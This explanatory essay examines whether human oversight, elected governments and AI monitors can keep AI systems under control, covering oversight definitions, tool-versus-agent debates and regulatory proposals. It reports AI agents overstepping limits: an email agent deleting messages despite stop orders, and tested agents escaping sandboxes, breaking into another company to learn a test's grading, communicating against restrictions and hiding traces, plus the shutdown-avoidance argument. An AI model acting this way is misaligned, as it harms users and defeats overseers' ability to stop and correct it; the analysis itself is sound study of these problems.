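# Can human oversight and public institutions keep AI under control, and can AI help them do it?

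## What it means to keep AI under human control

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what an AI system may do, and to stop or correct it when it does something else. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about how much control people have now and whether they will keep it. A common optimistic view holds that AI is a tool its makers can control, that elected governments and other public institutions can set the rules for it, and that AI systems can help enforce those rules by watching other AI systems.

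One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company might fully control its AI systems while no legislature manages to write a rule that binds the company. A legislature might pass sound rules without providing the staff to enforce them. The claim about enforcement also partly depends on the claim about tools, because an AI overseer (an AI system that people use to watch, test, judge or report on other AI systems) is of little use if its makers cannot control it.

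In this debate, a tool is an AI system that acts only as its users direct and whose behaviour its makers can limit and predict. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by itself, for example by running code or using websites. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) likens earlier language models, which produce text on request, to copilots, and agents to autopilots. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for the user's consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who pays if someone gets hurt. An agent could still be a tool in this sense, but whether today's agents are tools is an empirical question.

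As of December 2026, the leading AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In July 2026, a group of them broke into another company's platform during a test.

Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. It is different from control, because a badly misaligned system is still under control if people can switch it off at any moment. A system that nobody could stop is not under control, even if it behaves well and never does any harm.

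### Seeing a failure and stopping it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and acts through the accounts the user connects to it. Yue had come to trust it after trying it on a small "toy" inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She had also told it to confirm with her before acting, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages in bulk without asking. She repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone, and when that failed she ran to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). By her own account in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when she killed every process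 on the machine. Yue suspects that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its session when it grows too long and can lose early instructions. The story rests on her own posts and screenshots.

Until Yue reached the computer she had oversight without control. She could see the deletions and could not prevent them.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. They use "control" for operational measures that people build in before a system runs, or exercise while it runs, to prevent a failure. Oversight happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give firms a reason to avoid the next one. Some oversight is also meant to prevent failures, as when software flags an anomaly and alerts a person, but that works only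 if the person then has a control to use, which Yue did not have on her phone.

How much this matters depends on the system. Banks that miss a fraudulent payment can sometimes reverse it, so review after the fact is useful. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance, which they can do because they know the system and the conditions it will meet. General-purpose AI fits neither case well. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that edit the code of a complex program. Developers can test the result, but a person watching the edits often cannot tell what they will do. Manheim and Homewood conclude that no existing method of supervision is enough for some uses, and that a company that merely reports having a "human in the loop" has not shown that anyone meaningfully supervises the system.

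They concede that the boundary depends partly on how one describes the system. A factory inspector who rejects faulty goods oversees the system if it consists only of the machines, but is part of its controls if it includes the whole factory.

### A working definition of human oversight

Other writers count the power to stop a system as part of oversight, and most of the debate follows this broader usage. Human oversight then means that assigned people monitor an AI system and step in when its behaviour or output creates a risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition. It was written partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper defines oversight as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One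 or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd is not exercising it, and an organisation has to give named people the job and train them for it.

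Their main example is a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency doctors then use this output to diagnose the patient. The risks include missed bleeds, late diagnoses and needless treatment.

Oversight of such a tool happens in several layers at once. A radiologist who corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient exercises what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. Systemic oversight covers many cases, as when a system designer notices that the tool's accuracy has drifted and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces law and contract; a hospital's compliance officer might order a retraining based on patient reports. Information has to pass between these layers because the radiologist can overrule the tool on a single scan but cannot repair it, and the designer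 who can retrain it never meets the patient.

Gaube and colleagues also rank levels of success by difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so the radiologist reads the scan unaided. Error detection is harder because the tool still appears to be working, and the radiologist has to notice that a particular answer is wrong. The hardest is synergy, in which the radiologist overrides the tool when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. A hospital that has arranged for handover has therefore not shown that its doctors catch the tool's mistakes.

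To monitor well, overseers need the right information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that will work in the circumstances. Yue met all of these conditions except the last. Organisations that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

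Gaube and colleagues applied their proposed framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. These applications test whether the framework helps people plan, but not whether it reduces harm. The researchers also acknowledge that real-time oversight, their main concern, may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

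### What people lose when they lose control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside set limits and people cannot promptly stop or correct it. By this definition, Yue lost control of OpenClaw, briefly and with little harm. Many writers reserve the phrase for something far worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, uses it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch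 dangerous behaviour in time. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened are often using different definitions.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive form of loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer steer the decisions that matter, even though no system evades them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account on losses of this broader sort. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about without any effort, such as the sun rising.

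According to Chin and colleagues, control has four requirements. First, people must be able to set goals and change those that fail. Second, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, the means they use must be able to handle whatever conditions arise, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. A heating system too weak for a blizzard does not control a room's temperature, however good its thermostat. Fourth, when people delegate work, the goals of those who do it must fit well enough with their own. A delivery company, for example, influences its drivers through constraints and bonuses rather than steering the trucks itself, and it stays in control as long as the parcels arrive.

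According to Chin and colleagues, someone is in control of a plausible goal if they have available a system (any arrangement of people and machines) that can reliably achieve it. A person can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one is a step towards the other. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, judges lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts.

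This definition is so broad that a stalled career and a runaway AI system both count as lost control, and it gives regulators no threshold for acting. It is useful because Chin and colleagues ask two questions about every claim of control: who has it, and at what level? For example, a company may have complete control of its AI system while the public controls neither the company nor the system.

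### The chain from voters to the AI system

In a democracy, control over AI is delegated in steps. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a law and leaves an agency to apply it. The agency sets requirements for companies, and a company appoints an overseer, human or machine, to watch the AI system. Political scientists have studied the early steps. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparative study of 17 West European countries, follows delegation from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

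Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that acts the agent, a usage much older than "AI agent". Jensen and Meckling showed in 1976 that delegation has a cost whenever the two differ in interests or information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three components of this cost: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

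Information asymmetry means that the party being overseen knows more about its own conduct than the overseer does. Legislators know more than voters about the deals behind a bill, and a company knows more than its regulator about what its AI system did in testing. The problem grows with each link in the chain of delegation, because news of a failure has to pass back through every link. Voters can punish a lapse only if the overseer noticed it, the company reported it and the agency or the press made it public. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that the gap widens when a government itself uses AI. Outside vendors also often set some of the terms on which officials delegate.

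Diverging aims weaken the same links. A legislator wants re-election, a company wants revenue, and an agency may slide into regulatory capture, serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. The agency also has less to bargain with than an ordinary principal, because it did not hire the company and usually cannot replace it. Strøm (2000) found parliamentary government better suited to avoiding a bad choice of agent than to dealing with an agent who misbehaves once in office. AI poses both problems, since a system that passes its tests before release may behave differently afterwards.

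At the last link the agent is a machine, and the theory has to change. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an AI agent has no interests of its own, so the usual remedy of incentive pay does not work. The principal still cannot write down everything it wants, and the agent acts on material the principal never sees, such as a seller's web page. Giving the agent wider powers saves the principal time on review but increases what can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues are less sure that the machine's aims can be ignored, since a model can acquire goals in training that conflict with its developers' intentions. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. Whether or not the program has desires, it had learned something other than what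 its trainers meant to teach, and its behaviour during training gave no sign of this.

Better instructions alone would not close the gap either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats mismatched aims and unequal information as independent sources of misalignment, so even a system with a perfectly specified objective can fail the people it acts for if they cannot check what it produces. Kolt doubts that the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret, at superhuman speed and scale.

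### Four positions

People hold four main positions on whether this chain can hold, and some hold more than one. The first is that AI is a tool, and that the people who build and use it can keep it within limits. The second is that elected governments can and should set those limits. The third is that people can use AI systems to watch, test and help regulate other AI systems. The fourth is that humans will lose control of AI, or should hand over control.

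## The case that AI is a tool people can control

The most developed case for calling AI a tool is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large. They use "normal" to mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think that keeping control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

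Narayanan and Kapoor offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader can accept one without the others. For example, someone who thinks today's agents are too unpredictable to count as tools might still want companies to build tools instead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe only what they regard as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also decline to say what might come after the advanced AI they have in mind, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

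### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor split the arrival of a technology into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, people and organisations decide to use the products and rearrange their work around them. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, trace one example from language models to AI code editors to individuals who use the editors to make simple apps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic transformation to take decades even if invention is fast, because the later stages are slow.

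Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives examples of slow adoption. Hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

On this view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so companies, customers, courts and regulators have many chances to step in between a new capability and its effects on society. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, in budgets, laws and access rights, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry little about self-improving AI. In September 2025 they also thought that researchers were nowhere close to building it. That judgement has held up poorly, since AI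 now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but their argument about outside limits does not depend on it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from slow adoption does not cover attackers, who do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, as they acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). It also does not cover an agent that breaks out of a test, before there is any product or customer.

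### Power depends on permission

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on both the system and its setting, and people control the setting. A highly capable program with no network connection and no bank account can do very little. They argue that people's power over nature likewise comes more from their tools and institutions than from their brains. They therefore consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent.

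This led them to make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, so better tools raise it too. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters had matched a team of professionals in a comparison run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The prediction has not failed, but AI forecasters would not have to improve much more to disprove it.

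If a system's power comes from the permissions people give it, they can control it without first giving it the right goals. Besides alignment and human approval of each step, Narayanan and Kapoor point to auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses some threshold, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. If Summer Yue's agent had been able to label her emails but not delete them, it would have done little damage even after losing its instructions, and she would not have had to run to her computer.

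Ordinary software engineers already use most of these methods, which strengthens the argument. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But every permission withheld also makes the agent less useful. Kolt's imagined retail agent, for example, cannot do its job unless it can spend money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to manage this by supervising more, so that controlling AI becomes a growing share of employees' work. This approach works only if employees are good at supervising AI.

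### Resilience instead of restriction

In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic argument but not their view of risk. Thompson thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling a product. Kapoor and Narayanan identify three features of such action: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, they argue, the stronger the justification it needs.

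Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who has dangerous AI capabilities. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and by their estimate rivals match the leading models within months. To delay the spread for longer than that, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and perhaps also research publications. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became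 the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example is software that finds security flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the danger of catastrophic misuse seriously and still reaches a similar conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a strict nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and would damage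 freedom.

The history is only partly reassuring. As Kapoor and Narayanan say, fifteen-year-olds could once knock major shopping sites offline, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it underwhelming. They are therefore comparing how restrictions would probably work in practice with a resilience programme that governments have mostly not built. They know this but would still rather fix ordinary policymaking, because the next technology will need it too.

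Resilience also differs from control. It limits the damage when an agent attacks a hospital's network, but it doesn't stop the agent.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and elsewhere broke into real systems. AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as alignment failures that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly. Security practitioners mostly blamed companies for negligently skipping basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) side mainly with the security practitioners, though with some large reservations.

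They agree that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and they think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But they disagree that thirty-year-old security practice is enough. They say controlling agents is "not a solved problem", and they expect people to keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in control. They want that investment to fund research on better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

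Unlike the safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan think an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would list specific dangers and build defences against each. They put cyberattacks first because agents can carry them out by themselves, but they think biological and military risks also need attention. In May they asked whether language models added enough to existing hacking tools to justify extraordinary measures. By September they thought that agents might soon make widespread attacks possible and that the evidence justified urgent action.

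Kapoor and Narayanan say that one of their central claims, the continuity hypothesis, held up. The hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour will show itself while it is still fairly harmless, so that people have time to react. They think the rogue agents of 2026 fit this because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and became notorious long before they could do serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure.

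They also list what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, before wide deployment. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underplayed how much better a model can be at some tasks than at others, so they underestimated how fast AI could improve in a field like cybersecurity.

These concessions are bigger than they may look in a list. The 2025 argument placed both the risks and the best chances to intervene at deployment, and concluded that people need not worry so much about the speed of development. That conclusion needs revising if an agent can attack another company during a test. The admission about precautions weakens the claim that control is easy, because a company that doesn't do the engineering lacks control, however easy the engineering may be. The remaining claim is that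 people can keep control if they invest in it. Kapoor and Narayanan call themselves cautiously optimistic that this will happen.

The evidence for continuity is also weaker than they suggest, because people can only count the incidents they have found. Some of the agents' other activity, including an attack on a software repository, came to light weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do. If Verma is right, the clumsy agents are the ones that get caught, so people can infer little from them about the agents that haven't been caught.

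### LeCun and the leaky sandbox

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further than Kapoor and Narayanan. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are deeply worried about AI, but he has "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents and considers them "totally preventable", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The companies were supposed to confine their agents to sandboxes, closed environments where a program can run without touching anything outside. LeCun says that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed, that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity, and that the agents did exactly what people asked them to do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

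This view goes with a long-held belief that AI is "just another set of tools", as LeCun told Angelo (2026) in May. In October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule people. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Jensen Huang similarly says in Nolan (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*, that AI is "completely in our control" and that agents can be contained. Both men have a commercial interest here. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI runs on, and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative to language models.

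LeCun's point about the sandboxes is well supported, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree with it. His claim that the agents did exactly what people asked is harder to accept. OpenAI gave them a test, but nobody told them to break into another company to find out how the test was graded. Some of them also talked to each other despite restrictions meant to prevent it. Because they ignored these limits while pursuing the goal, they were not tools in the sense used in this debate.

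Even if better containment would have held these agents, it might not hold stronger ones. LeCun replies that progress is gradual, so engineers will have time to improve containment. But when he said in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces what people already know, he made an exception for mathematics and software. Breaking out of a sandbox is a software problem, and an AI system can be very good at it while being mediocre at most other things. Kapoor and Narayanan say they underestimated this jaggedness.

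LeCun's comparison of AI with jets supports his case less than he thinks. Flying is safe because manufacturers must prove to regulators that their designs are safe, and because outside investigators examine every crash. If AI needs the same oversight, people can control it only where those institutions exist.

### Must a system have goals of its own to escape control?

Some writers defend the tool view by arguing about what AI is. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) claim that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory. Ken Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford.

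They argue that an AI system with general intelligence would not carry out a ruinous command literally. They are responding to the common fear that a system will carry out a harmless request so single-mindedly that it deceives, steals or kills to complete it. Chess engines are that single-minded, but they operate in a closed world, where the goal never changes and every situation is a legal position on the board. To be dangerous in the open world, a system would need general intelligence, which they argue includes the ability to notice that a plan has become absurd and question it. A system without this ability would not be general enough to be the all-powerful machine that people fear.

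Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders" because a model continues the story that its context has set in motion. When a plan runs into obstacles, a person can ask whether it still makes sense, but a model can only look for the next step. In their view, giving the model a robot body or a web browser does not change this, because it interprets everything new as part of the same plot. They attribute what looks like rebellion to the limits of the model's generality.

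Even if all of this is true of today's models, a system can still break its limits when nobody is able to stop it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended, and he could not stop it. The program had no goals and no thoughts about its plan, and OpenClaw did not need any to empty Yue's inbox.

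The inability to question a plan may even make matters worse. Hinton worries mainly about systems that pursue the goals people give them. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he warns that such a system may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, with no bad actor involved. In the standard example, an agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so preventing shutdown becomes a useful step. A system that could question whether the task was worth this might let itself be switched off, whereas a plot extender would carry on.

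The supposed contradiction comes from treating the ability to revise the means to an end as the same as the ability to question the end itself. Agents already revise their means when a command fails and they try a different route. Archer and Suhendra don't show that a system must master questioning its ends before it becomes very good at revising its means. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Archer and Suhendra also grant that people often carry out other people's plans thoughtlessly, and people who do so can cause a great deal of harm.

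A more modest version of the argument is still plausible. An AI system waging a long campaign against human control would meet constant surprises, and it might get stuck if it never rethinks its plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would get stuck early enough for people to stay in control. The argument about responsibility is also persuasive. If a model cannot make a plan its own, the people who started the plan must answer for it.

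In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) defends a similar position against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that AI is an agent and no longer a tool. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, and holds that machines currently cannot do these things. This definition is a sensible way to decide who deserves blame, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether an off switch will work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called AI a "creature", but that doesn't settle the question either.

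### The proposal to build only tools

Some people accept that AI could become something other than a tool, and conclude that companies should not let it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, an agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A "tool AI" makes the same calculation but only shows the user the recommended action, its likely results and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do. His example was Google Maps, which finds the fastest route but does not drive the car. He suggested that even very powerful AI might take this form, and thought the institute had neglected the possibility.

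A program that only gives advice cannot act on a bad plan, but the user still has to judge the advice. A driver can see at once that a route runs through a lake, but ten thousand lines of recommended code are much harder to judge, as Manheim and Homewood pointed out. If the user approves whatever the tool recommends, the only difference between the tool and an agent is that someone has to click to approve.

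The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He argues first that tools will lose to agents economically, because having a person read and approve each recommendation is slow and expensive. In stock trading, for example, a firm whose program only advises will lose to a firm whose program trades. Each user therefore has a reason to connect the tool's output directly to the action, and each company has a reason to sell a product that already does so. Branwen also argues that agents will be more capable. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next or how to use its computing time will learn more than one that cannot, so agents should become better even at the work people wanted tools for.

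The market has since moved the way Gwern expected. Companies that began with chatbots now sell agents, and Yue gave OpenClaw her inbox because an assistant that only suggested which emails to delete would have saved her less time. This is good evidence that incentives favor agents, but it does not show that tool AI is impossible, because governments can change incentives. For example, the law stops airlines from flying with one pilot, even though doing so would save them money.

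In 2026, a coalition of campaigners circulated a declaration calling for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that increase what people can do instead of replacing them. Its signatories want every powerful system to have a mechanism that lets its operators shut it down promptly. They would forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They also want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

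Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool, but they argue against policies close to this kind of ban. It restricts companies to prevent a harm that has not happened, and they think the idea of the feared system is incoherent. The campaigners think AI will stay a tool only if the law requires it.

The declaration does not prohibit agents. Its signatories would let companies build highly autonomous systems whose controllability is "not obvious", subject to independent review before development starts. Somebody would have to decide which systems need that review, and the companies that want to build them would hold most of the evidence.

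## The case for rules set by elected governments

People who want binding public rules for AI give two separate arguments for having elected governments set them. The first, about legitimacy, is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, through representatives they can vote out. The second, about incentives, is that competing companies spend too little on safety when much of the benefit goes to others. The first would hold even if every AI company were careful, and the second would hold even in a country without elections.

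### A say for those who bear the risk

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has said there is a low chance, 10% at most, that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A surgeon needs a patient's consent before imposing a risk of that size. AI companies cannot ask eight billion people for consent, and nobody can avoid this risk by refusing to use AI. The all-affected principle in political theory holds that everyone a decision affects should have some part in making it. Elections are the usual way to give large numbers of people a say in decisions.

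The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, applies the same idea to schools and public agencies. Daly argues that before a school board signs a contract for an AI system, it should publish in plain language what data the system needs and who can suspend it if something goes wrong. The board should then tell people which of their concerns changed the contract.

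The legitimacy argument also supports an elected government's decision not to regulate. American voters elected Donald Trump, who wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If legitimacy is all that matters, his administration's choice not to seek new safety laws is as good as a choice to seek them. Supporters of rules can reply that a statute, unlike a president's judgement, goes through public debate and binds the next president too. They also point to the midterm elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. The public policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy says in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that voters sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI". But a vote for a party is weak evidence of what people want on any one subject.

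Risks that cross borders are a harder problem. A farmer in Kenya bears some of the risk that a company in San Francisco creates, but cannot vote in US congressional elections. National laws cannot give that farmer a say, which is one reason some supporters of rules also want international agreements.

### Why competing companies underinvest in safety

Commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom on safety, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to giving Amodei a leading role in regulation but fully agrees with him about the race.

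To see how the race works, suppose companies A and B each decide whether to invest in safety. If neither does, each earns 6. An investment costs the company that makes it 3 and is worth 2 to each company, because an accident at either one would frighten both companies' customers.

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 5, B earns 8 |
| A does not invest | A earns 8, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

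A earns 1 more by not investing, whether B invests (8 instead of 7) or not (6 instead of 5). The same is true of B. So neither invests and each earns 6, although each would earn 7 if both invested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include the public's losses. If each investment would also spare the public a loss of 10, the public loses 20 when neither company invests, and neither company has a reason to count that loss.

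A law can change the companies' choices. If the government fines a company more than 1 for not investing, investing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine must be more than 2.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise says they can slow down "any time they want to". Both are right that a company can act alone, but in the table, a company that slows down alone loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. After training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh,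 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

Companies can sometimes escape the dilemma without a law. If they expect to compete for years and each can see what the other is doing, each can threaten to stop investing if the other does. Under that threat, a company that cheats gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round. The threat fails if a company thinks the race will soon be over. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a company that believes this has little reason to care about later rounds.

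Reputation can also help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which engineers and customers favour responsible companies. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a reputation worth more than 1 would be enough to make investing worthwhile. The evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's account of his own company. Even he does not think reputation is enough, arguing that one company's defection can put the public at risk however safely the others behave.

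That remark describes a different situation from the one in the table. If a single careless company can cause a catastrophe, an investment may be worth nothing unless both companies make one. Each company would then invest if it were sure the other would, because it would earn 7 instead of 6, but it would earn only 3 if it invested alone. Here the companies need assurance about each other more than they need fines, and outside inspectors who report on both might be enough. That could work with two companies, but with a dozen in several countries, one that refuses inspection can undo the arrangement.

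### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's November essay outlines a US law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company, would see roughly what employees see.

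The plan's last two parts concern speed. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. The government would also set capability thresholds, and a company could train or deploy a model beyond them only if its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

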